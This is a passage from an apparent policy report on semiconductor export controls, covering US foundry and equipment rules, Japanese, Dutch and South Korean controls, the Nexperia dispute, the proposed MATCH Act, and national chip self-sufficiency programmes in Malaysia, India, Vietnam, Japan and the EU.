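The new restriction is also badly targeted for less advanced chips. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so even the largest die would have only about 25 billion transistors. The old transistor limit would therefore have cleared any single-die 16-nanometre chip. A Malaysian company now needs US approval or a licence even for a small Wi-Fi chip made on that process. BIS could fix this by letting foundries clear chips from the affected countries below a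 much lower limit, such as 5 billion transistors. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 5 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,000, which is below every threshold.

These costs should not affect most of Penang's current work. Many chips for cars and industrial equipment are made with older processes that the presumption does not cover, and large customers such as Intel and Infineon are approved designers. The costs fall mainly on small local designers and the plants that hope to serve them.

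Other countries' factories could lose orders too. 이 reports concern about Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. Six Korean packagers, including Samsung, are on the approved list. Small designers without approval were the main users of the transistor-count routes, so a packager's place on the list is now worth less. KESM is in the same position in Malaysia. Its certificate can still help a Philippine or Japanese designer, but not a Malaysian one.

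In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association raised the American industry's concerns about the original rule in comments and questions on individual provisions (SIA, 2025). Companies had asked BIS for clearer guidance on checking customers, and BIS presented the process and transistor tests as the "bright-line rules" they needed. BIS also argued that the burden would be small because designers in Taiwan and the allied countries provide the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue, which is a good reply to TSMC's concerns but does little to address those of a start-up in Kuala Lumpur.

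In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defends the narrower routes by saying they give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Approval does provide oversight, because officials see who owns a chip designer before its first wafer leaves the foundry. It is less clear whether this justifies treating a Wi-Fi chip the same way as an accelerator, and companies can raise that question in their comments on the rule.

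### What packaging plants know

Unlike customs officers, a packaging plant's staff know how many dies go into each package, whether the customer has supplied high-bandwidth memory, how many chips the plant has finished and where it has sent them. If a company that says it makes camera chips asks for four large dies and several stacks of that memory in one package, the plant's engineers will see at once that the claim is false.

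Under the January 2025 US rule, foundries report information about authorised designers to Washington, but no one has to send a copy to the country where the plant operates. Malaysia could ask packagers in Penang for the same details, perhaps as a condition of their export permits. The records could also help prosecutors meet the knowledge test in Malaysia's catch-all clause. For example, an email in which a customer refused to name the end user would be useful evidence.

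Plants would probably resist routine disclosure. Chip designs are trade secrets, and a customer who feared a leak could take its business to Taiwan or the Philippines. The government could reduce that risk by asking only for the customer's name and owners, the number of chips, whether they include high-bandwidth memory, and the delivery address, none of which reveals the design. But even with complete records from Penang, the government would learn little about the servers in Johor, because most of the accelerators in those servers were packaged in Taiwan.

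## Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands: controls by advanced producers

TSMC could make accelerators without Malaysia's packaging plants, but not for long without Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresist (a light-sensitive film that coats the wafers) and South Korean high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments can therefore withhold products that China needs to build its own accelerators.

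Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have no such advantage with finished accelerators. Their control lists follow Wassenaar's, so they have the same gap for newer servers as India's list, and none of the three countries appears to have copied the full set of US thresholds. A dealer in Osaka who sells a B300 server to an internet company in Shenzhen needs a US licence but might not need a Japanese one.

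### Japan's equipment list and catch-all reform

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. On 23 July 2023 it began requiring permits for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment. Eleven deposit thin films on wafers and four are for lithography. The rest etch, clean or heat wafers, or inspect the masks that carry chip patterns. Exporters can use simplified bulk licences for 42 friendly countries and territories. METI's ordinance does not mention China, but China is not one of the 42, so each sale there needs its own permit.

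The Japanese list resembles the American one, but the United States also restricts equipment based on which factory will use it. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply even unlisted tools to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. Japan's rules depend on what a machine can do, so Tokyo Electron, the country's largest toolmaker, could sell such a plant a machine that falls just short of the thresholds.

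METI reformed its catch-all clause in October 2025. Previously, exporters had to check for conventional military uses on their own initiative only when selling to a few countries under UN arms embargoes. For sales to China, they needed a permit on those grounds only if METI told them to apply. Exporters of certain sensitive goods must now check the user and the use themselves, and apply for a permit if they find a link to conventional weapons. METI can also require a permit for a sale to a trusted country if it suspects that the goods will be sent on to another country. It could use that power to stop a shipment to a front company in Europe, but the clause still doesn't cover sales to a Chinese factory with purely civilian customers.

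Japanese law, unlike American law, does not continue to apply to goods after they are exported. METI can require a foreign buyer to promise not to resell a machine without METI's consent, and it can refuse later permits if the buyer breaks that promise. Japan has no counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, so METI cannot claim authority over a Korean machine merely because the machine relies on a Japanese patent.

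Japan has also used export permits against South Korea, a fellow supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime labour, METI ended bulk licences for South Korean purchases of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides, all used to make chips or displays. Japan cited weaknesses in Korean export controls. It restored normal treatment in 2023, but by then Korean manufacturers had spent more than three years looking for other suppliers.

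### How the Netherlands controls lithography

The Netherlands licenses exports under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, which gives all member states a common control list. The list includes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers then bought deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light and were not yet restricted.

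Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it to require licences for the better DUV machines from 1 September 2023, along with some deposition equipment. To decide which lithography machines are good enough to need a licence, officials first calculate the finest detail that a machine can print:

minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

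Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's *immersion* machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres, the result is:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

That is below the limit of 45 nanometres, so the machine may need a licence. The figure for a "dry" machine with a numerical aperture of 0.93 is about 52 nanometres, so that machine does not need one.

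The other measurement is overlay, how precisely the machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. It matters because Chinese engineers make features finer than 36 nanometres by exposing the same wafer several times, and a small misalignment ruins the chip. The 2023 Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. That included ASML's NXT:2000i, at about 1.4 nanometres, but not the older NXT:1980i, at about 1.6.

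The United States covered the older machines itself. In November 2023 it removed the *de minimis* exemption for equipment with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if the equipment was going to an advanced Chinese plant. A single American part then brought an NXT:1980i under US law. The exemption would return if the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024. Adopting the American limit gave the Dutch government control over licensing decisions, and ASML went back to applying in The Hague for licences to export these machines. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

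EU law leaves gaps when one member state adds its own export controls. The Dutch additions apply to exports from the Netherlands, but goods can generally move between member states without a dual-use licence. If a German factory sold a second-hand NXT:1980i to China, the Dutch rule would not automatically apply. Article 10 lets Germany require a licence because the item is on another member state's national list, but German officials would have to know about the sale and tell the exporter that it needs a licence.

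The EU's catch-all clause covers uses in weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Member states have disagreed about whether the EU's 1989 declaration on arms sales to China counts as an embargo for this purpose. The regulation also covers brokering and transit, mainly when they are linked to weapons. Dutch officials can attach resale conditions to a licence, but the EU does not claim a general right to license re-exports by foreign companies.

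### South Korea's memory and its factories in China

South Korea's trade ministry licenses exports of listed "strategic items" under the Foreign Trade Act. A state agency, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, helps exporters work out whether their products are on the list. Exporters need a "situational permit", the Korean catch-all control, for unlisted goods that could contribute to conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The act also regulates transit, transshipment and brokering. A separate law on industrial technology lets the government review transfers of "national core technologies", including advanced memory designs, even when no goods leave the country.

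The tightest limits on Korean memory come from Washington. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the US control list and used the foreign direct product rule to cover stacks made in South Korea. The test is how much data a stack can move for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Each working memory stack in the fastest common H100 moves about 670 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 5.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The limit is 2, and BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded it. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need an American licence to sell separate stacks to China, although BIS applies a different test to memory already packaged with a processor. South Korea does not appear to have an equivalent control of its own.

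Samsung and SK Hynix also depend on American permission to run their factories in China. Samsung makes roughly a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave both firms a one-year exemption. A year later it made the exemption open-ended by naming their plants "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment there without individual licences.

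BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year and would license equipment to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. The United States then approved shipments for 2026 as an annual package, which spared the companies hundreds of separate applications but required them to get approval again for 2027. Memory factories constantly replace parts and move to new processes every couple of years, so a plant that cannot upgrade gradually loses its value even if it keeps running.

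| | Japan | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | EU dual-use regulation and Dutch equipment rules | Foreign Trade Act |
| National controls on chipmaking tools | 23 types since July 2023, with later additions | Since September 2023; widened in 2024 and 2025 | Mostly internationally agreed items |
| Catch-all clause | Mass-destruction and conventional weapons | Mass-destruction weapons; military use in embargoed countries | Mass-destruction and conventional weapons |
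| Resale abroad | Buyer's pledge to METI | Licence conditions | End-user undertakings |
| Exempt from the December 2024 US rule on foreign-made tools | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows the clearest American reward for aligning with US controls. When BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chip tools in December 2024, it exempted equipment exported from 33 countries whose controls it trusted, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea was not among them, so its toolmakers may need American licences for sales that a Japanese rival can make with a permit from METI.

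### Sales to China rose after the controls

ASML's annual accounts do not show the collapse in Chinese sales that opponents of the controls had feared.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% in the following year. Samsung's reported sales to China rose from 42 trillion won in 2023 to 65 trillion in 2024, though a recovery in memory prices explains much of the increase.

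Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment ahead of further restrictions and building many plants for older types of chip that the controls do not cover. The cost of alignment is the additional sales that equipment makers could have made, which do not appear in any accounts. ASML estimated in January 2024 that the new licensing rules would reduce its sales in China by 10% to 15%. Based on its 2023 sales there, that is €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion a year. The estimate excludes EUV machines, which ASML has never been able to sell in China.

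Some of the earlier growth in ASML's sales to China came from customers stockpiling machines they would otherwise have bought later. China now accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). That share has fallen since 2024, probably more because of the stockpiles and booming demand elsewhere than because of new Dutch rules.

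Samsung has reported a more direct loss from US limits on AI chips for China. Its chip division's operating profit fell to 0.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2025, from about 6.5 trillion a year earlier. The company attributed part of the fall to inventory it had to write down because of the limits. It did not publish a separate figure for their effect, and its memory business also had problems that quarter.

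### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and household electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half-owned by a company on the list, which threatened Nexperia's access to American technology.

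The next day, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order gave the minister power to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It also barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but ordinary production could continue.

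The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) blames Nexperia's chief executive for improper transfers of money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. An Amsterdam court separately suspended him at the request of other board members. The ministry presents its order as a response to one company's management, unconnected with export policy. But according to court papers, American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to win an exemption from the US rule.

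China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent many of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The head of its Chinese business says the Dongguan plant had handled about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reported that by mid-October carmakers and their suppliers were worried about running short of chips. Honda later halted production at a car plant in Mexico because of the shortage.

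The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025, seven weeks after issuing it, and described China's steps to restore supplies as "a show of goodwill". The Netherlands had started the dispute by using its own law, but part of the settlement came from a trade deal between the United States and China, in which China had already agreed to let the shipments resume.

Nexperia remained split after the order was suspended. The officials whom the Dutch court appointed to oversee the company say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost Chinese output. It is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants over an alleged rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*,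 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A court in Dongguan had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets there. Each side can enforce judgments mainly in its own territory, so a permanent split looks likely, although the appointed officials deny planning one.

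The case is an imperfect guide to retaliation over export controls, because the Dutch government had intervened in a Chinese-owned company rather than restricted a product. But it shows that a country can be powerful in one part of the chip industry and exposed in another. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines did not protect carmakers from delays in getting chips from Dongguan.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress who think that Japan and the Netherlands have moved too slowly want to set them a deadline. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from a Washington think tank, names ASML, Nikon and Canon as its main targets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, would work as follows:

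1. Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies list the equipment and Chinese facilities to be covered.
2. They immediately begin asking supplier countries to control that equipment for the whole of China, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing the listed facilities.
3. After 150 days, they certify that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
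4. For the countries they name, they extend US jurisdiction to the equipment and its parts, and prohibit servicing at the listed facilities.

If the president signed that version on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The bill would apply to any foreign product with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, whereas the ordinary *de minimis* limit for China is 25%. South Korea and Germany could also count as supplier countries because the definition covers any friendly country that makes the listed equipment.

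A country that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted. If it then weakened its rules, the United States would have 60 days to restore the American controls.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defence bill containing the Chip Security Act also includes a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in the article, says the softened act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. The act's inclusion superseded Senator Ruben Gallego's prediction, reported by IO+ on the morning of 8 December, that the measure might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act.

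### Servicing machines already in China

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American companies bear an unfair share of the cost of chip controls. "This status quo puts American companies last," Senator Pete Ricketts says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Servicing can account for up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

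A ban on servicing could affect far more machines than a ban on new sales. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 of the machines may now be running in Chinese plants, IO+ reports. Some of these machines help make Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time in the plants to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the equipment would stop working within a year without them.

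That forecast is probably too strong. Most of those engineers are Chinese employees or subcontractors, who could do the same work for a new employer. Parts are a bigger obstacle, because a DUV machine needs a working laser, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton supply most of these lasers. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to provide substitutes. Chinese firms can already make competitive etching and deposition tools, but they have nothing comparable to ASML's immersion machines, so a servicing ban would do the most damage in lithography.

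IO+ reports that ASML would lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue by the usual estimate, and that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales are at risk in total. The $9 billion figure assumes that ASML loses its whole Chinese market, including machines for ordinary chips. The softened bill may not cut off that whole market.

### The case for national discretion

The Dutch government's objection is mainly about who decides on ASML's exports. It told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The lower house of parliament asked the US Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (ANP, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026).

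Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarizes a POLITICO report. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." German companies have a direct interest, since Zeiss makes ASML's optics and Trumpf makes the lasers for its EUV machines.

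Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls had "no leakage". That may be true of unlicensed exports, but the American complaint is about machines that ASML sold legally. The sales figures support the complaint. The Dutch licence requirement came eleven months after the first US equipment controls, and ASML's sales to China more than doubled in 2023. Even if many of those machines went to plants that make older chips, slow coordination gave Chinese buyers time to stock up.

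Discretion also has practical advantages. Dutch officials know ASML's machines better than American officials do, and can set limits that spare harmless sales, which help pay for research. The Dutch parliament argues that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Korea looked for new suppliers after Japan's 2019 export restrictions, which is a reason to take this argument seriously, although photoresist is much easier to replace than an immersion machine.

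American policy has also been less consistent than allied policy would have to be under the bill. While Congress considered how to stop ASML from repairing old machines, the administration was letting NVIDIA sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up a market that the United States had partly reopened to its own company. According to McGuire, the new defence bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, which partly answers this objection.

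The United States has tried before to force companies in allied countries to follow its export controls, and failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act more defensible because Washington has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands for years, and because both already accept some American authority over chip equipment. It also describes the resulting controls as almost permanent, which is overstated because the bill as introduced expires after five years.

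## What domestic chip programmes change

Disputes like the one over ASML's machines give governments a reason to want their own chips. Politicians usually call this goal self-sufficiency, but the word covers four aims that differ greatly in cost and in what they protect a country from.

| Aim | Protects against | What the country must still import |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling chips | Closure of packaging plants elsewhere | Finished wafers; packaging machines |
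| Making older chips (28 nanometres and above) | Shortages of simple chips for cars and appliances | Chipmaking machines and materials; all advanced chips |
| Designing AI chips | A foreign designer's prices, or its refusal to sell | Foundry services, memory, design software |
| Making leading-edge chips | Loss of supply from Taiwan | Lithography machines, materials, usually memory |

Only a leading-edge factory could give a country its own supply of accelerators, and it would still need Dutch machines and probably Korean memory.

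Governments often set targets that don't distinguish between these aims. India wants to meet 75% of its demand for chips by 2030 (*₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, IANS news agency, 2026). Its first silicon fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers) is not due to open until 2028, so India could probably get near 75% only by counting chips that Indian plants package from foreign wafers. Packaging those chips provides jobs in Gujarat, but an embargo on wafers would stop production.

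### Malaysia's strategy and the Arm agreement

Malaysia already assembles chips and wants to take on the other stages of making them. MITI's *National Semiconductor Strategy* (2024) has three phases. The first aims to improve packaging, produce more older chips and develop local design companies. The second adds advanced design and fabrication, and the third aims to develop world-class Malaysian firms and attract big foreign buyers. The government wants RM500 billion of investment and 60,000 trained engineers by 2030.

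The Malaysian government plans to contribute at least RM25 billion (about $5.3 billion). Roughly a fifth of that comes from existing funds and schemes: RM2 billion from an energy fund, RM2 billion from a green-technology scheme and RM1.2 billion for training. For comparison, MITI notes that TSMC planned to invest $28 billion to $32 billion in 2024 alone.

By December 2025 the strategy had brought in more than RM85 billion of approved investment, 17% of the target, according to Bernama's *NSS Draws Over RM85 Bln In Approved Investments Through End-2025* (2026). It had also produced 18,062 of the 60,000 skilled workers it aims for. To reach the investment target, Malaysia needs about RM83 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, roughly twice the pace so far if the count began in January 2024.

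Foreign companies accounted for 95% of completed investment under Malaysia's National Semiconductor Strategy, or RM56.8 billion of RM59.85 billion, according to Bernama's *National Semiconductor Strategy Draws RM59.85 Mln Investments for Jan 2024-Sept 2025* (2026). (The title's "Mln" is an error; the text correctly gives the sum in billions.) Foreign-owned factories bring jobs and skills, but their head offices decide what they make and have to obey their own governments' export controls.

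For chip design, Malaysia is relying on Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most of the world's phones. The government will pay Arm $250 million over ten years for seven high-end chip blueprints, according to Fortune (2025), and hopes to create ten chip companies, each with annual revenue of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. *Malaysia minister says to pay Arm Holdings $250 million*, a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, reports that Malaysia plans to produce its own graphics processors (the type of chip that includes NVIDIA's accelerators) within five to ten years.

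The Malaysian government gives companies access to Arm's technology through "tokens". It offered the first four to Great Asic Technology, SkyeChip and Oppstar Technology in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Economy's *Government Strengthens National IC Design Capability Through Malaysia–Arm Strategic Partnership* (2026). By 13 July it had offered six tokens to four companies, and 1,530 people had joined training meant to reach 10,000, according to Bernama's *Four Malaysian Companies Receive Six Arm Technology Approvals* (2026). Half of the tokens are for Compute Subsystems, which are large ready-made blocks of processor design, and half are for Flexible Access, a cheaper licence to a range of simpler designs. The economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah, wants the resulting chips in production by 2030, according to The Star's *Malaysia targets Arm collaboration chips to enter production by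 2030* (2026).

The blueprints are cheaper than the chips based on them. The Star's *Arm tokens in hand, what now?* (2026) puts the likely cost of a chip that uses an Arm token at $80 million to $100 million. At that price, the $250 million payment to Arm would cover only two or three chips.

In October 2026 Malaysia unveiled six locally developed products with combined potential sales of RM300 million, or about $73 million, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia unveils homegrown chips worth RM300m* (2026). That is less than the likely cost of developing one Arm-based chip. The product closest to an AI accelerator is SkyeChip's MARS1000, a processor for running AI models in cameras, robots and factory systems rather than in data centres. Akmal said the companies still had to find customers and pass the industry's qualification tests.

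Malaysia is spending RM185 million (about $45 million) to move local firms into the advanced packaging that AI chips need, according to The Star's *RM185mil to drive advanced chip packaging* (2026). The money could pay for development work and some equipment, but not for a plant on the scale of TSMC's.

### India's first plants

India's cabinet approved the second phase of its chip programme, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026 with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees (roughly $14 billion), up from 760 billion rupees for the first phase. ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026) reports that the government expects the new phase to attract about 4 trillion rupees of investment.

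India has so far made most progress on chip packaging. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a government statement, lists 12 manufacturing projects approved in the first phase, worth 1.64 trillion rupees. Nine are packaging plants and only one is a silicon fab. Three companies, Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, have started commercial production, all of it packaging. The government also gave 105 start-ups and small companies access to professional design software.

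Tata Electronics is building the silicon fab at Dholera in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip (PSMC). The fab will cost $11 billion and should eventually process 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to equip India’s first commercial chip fab*. Tata planned to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but TrendForce reports that the date is now mid-2028.

The fab will also start with older technology than the 28-nanometre chips Tata's chairman had described as the starting point. Outlook Business reports that it will begin at 90 nanometres, a process Intel was already using for PC processors in 2004. Starting with an easier process is normal when one company teaches another to make chips, but it means that seven years after announcing its programme, India will be making chips for appliances and industrial equipment that have almost nothing to do with AI.

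### Vietnam, Japan and the European Union

Vietnam's first fab has a similar purpose. Viettel, a telecoms company owned by the defence ministry, began building it near Hanoi in January 2026 and plans trial production by the end of 2027, reportedly at 32 nanometres. The state can pay up to 30% of the cost, capped at 10 trillion dong (roughly $380 million). Viettel's military ownership could complicate equipment purchases, because toolmakers look more closely at customers with such links.

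Japan has skilled suppliers, but no Japanese company had made logic chips more advanced than about 40 nanometres. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, wants to skip several generations and make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology from IBM. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in 2025. Japan's government plans to bring its total support to about 2.9 trillion yen (some $19 billion) by March 2028, and 32 private companies invested a further 168 billion yen in February 2026. Rapidus expects to need more than 7 trillion yen in all.

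The European Union's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is meant to mobilise €43 billion and raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited the European Commission's own forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled just 5% of the expected funding, with the rest controlled by member states and companies. Three months later Intel cancelled a €30 billion fab in Magdeburg, the largest project planned under the act.

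| Programme | Money | Main target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | At least RM25 billion ($5.3 billion) of support | RM500 billion of investment by 2030 | RM85 billion approved by December 2025 |
| India | 1.275 trillion rupees ($14 billion) for the second phase | 75% of domestic demand by 2030 | Three packaging companies in production; first silicon fab due in mid-2028 |
| Vietnam | Up to 10 trillion dong ($380 million) for the first fab | Trial production by the end of 2027 | Construction began in January 2026 |
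| Japan (Rapidus) | 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) by March 2028 | 2-nanometre production from 2027 | Working test transistors in 2025 |
| European Union | €43 billion, public and private | 20% of the world market by 2030 | Forecast of 11.7% |

### What the Dholera fab has to import

Supporters of these programmes often claim that a country with its own fabs will be free of its partners' controls. Dholera is a good test of that claim because its main suppliers are publicly known.

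Engineers design chips with software that comes mostly from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, and may add a ready-made processor core from Arm. Tata's factory in Dholera will make chips with a process licensed from PSMC. Tata has mostly chosen suppliers that PSMC recommended (Hsiao, *Rare earth shortage reportedly threatens to delay Tata Electronics' wafer fab plans*), probably because engineers tune each of the several hundred steps in a process to a particular machine. ASML will supply the lithography machines. Tata has also signed agreements with Tokyo Electron, which makes deposition and etching tools, and with the German chemicals company Merck (Bhandari, 2026, *India’s Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing*).

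The table shows which of these inputs would normally need a US, Japanese or Dutch licence for delivery to an ordinary civilian buyer in India.

| Input | Main source | For 90-nanometre chips | For 28-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Licensed processor designs | Britain, United States | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
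| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Usually no licence | Dutch licence for immersion machines |
| Deposition and etching tools | United States, Japan | Usually no licence | Licence only for the more advanced tools |
| Chemicals | Japan, Germany | Japanese permit for some, such as hydrogen fluoride | Same |
| Servicing and parts | The toolmakers | Usually no licence | Dutch licence for some parts and software |

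The difference in lithography comes from the 45-nanometre limit in the Dutch rule. Dry machines fall outside the rule and are good enough for 90-nanometre chips, but chipmakers use immersion machines for the finest layers of 28-nanometre chips. Hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to clean and etch wafers, needs a permit because it is also an ingredient of nerve agents.

Dholera can therefore start with few licences but will need more as its technology advances. Rapidus already needs more, since it cannot print 2-nanometre chips without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which always need a Dutch licence to leave the EU. The United States has also controlled the technology for Rapidus's type of transistor since 2024, with exceptions for countries that adopt matching controls. Japan can get both the machines and the technology because the American and Dutch governments trust it, rather than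 because it has its own fab.

Even the entries marked "usually no licence" could change. ASML's NXT:1980i did not need a Dutch licence until 2024. In May 2025 the United States told design-software companies they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the order in July as part of a trade truce. Arm reportedly withheld its most powerful server designs from Alibaba in 2022 because it expected the British and American governments to refuse permission.

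The suppliers are not all Western either. Hsiao reports that a shortage of rare earths, whose refining China dominates, could delay production at Dholera.

### Whether a home-designed accelerator escapes US law

Suppose a Malaysian company does design its own accelerator, and the chip performs 700 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is:

700 × 8 = 5,600

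That is above the American threshold of 4,800. If TSMC makes the chip, the foreign direct product rule applies to it as it does to NVIDIA's chips, so TSMC would need an American licence to send the finished chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. The designer would also have to satisfy the American checks on foundry customers.

Moving production to Malaysia would not avoid the licence requirement, which also covers transfers within the country. A Malaysian fab could escape the foreign direct product rule only by using no major equipment based on American technology, and every fab that makes accelerators in volume probably uses some. Even SMIC, which makes Huawei's accelerators in China, relies on American and Dutch machines.

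Malaysia would gain more freedom with older chips. A 90-nanometre controller for washing machines is far below the AI thresholds, so a Malaysian fab could sell it to an ordinary Chinese appliance maker without an American licence. It could not sell to Huawei as freely, because the American restrictions on Huawei cover chips that foreign fabs make with American tools. The National Semiconductor Strategy nevertheless names Huawei, along with Apple and Lenovo, as an advanced-chip buyer that Malaysia hopes to attract, and calls Malaysia "the most neutral and non-aligned location" for making chips. Whatever the Malaysian government's foreign policy, a Malaysian fab could probably serve Huawei only with an American licence or without American equipment.

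So the claim that domestic production buys freedom from partners' controls is partly right for older chips and mostly wrong for accelerators.

### What full self-sufficiency would cost

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association published the best-known estimate of the cost of chip self-sufficiency in April 2021. It covers the capacity that each of the main chip regions, including the United States, China and Europe, would have to add to meet its own 2019 demand at every stage of production. Adding that capacity in every region would cost at least $1 trillion up front and another $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and would raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

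The $1 trillion is the total for all the regions, though people sometimes quote it as the price for one country. The association also had an interest in the answer, because its members sell chips worldwide and it was asking Congress to subsidise some American fabs rather than aim for complete independence. But the basic logic is sound, since many regional factories with smaller markets would cost more to run than a few big ones.

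The estimate is now too old to use directly. World chip sales rose from $412 billion in 2019 to about $792 billion in 2025. If the cost of self-sufficiency rose in proportion, it would now be:

$1 trillion × 792 ÷ 412 ≈ $1.9 trillion

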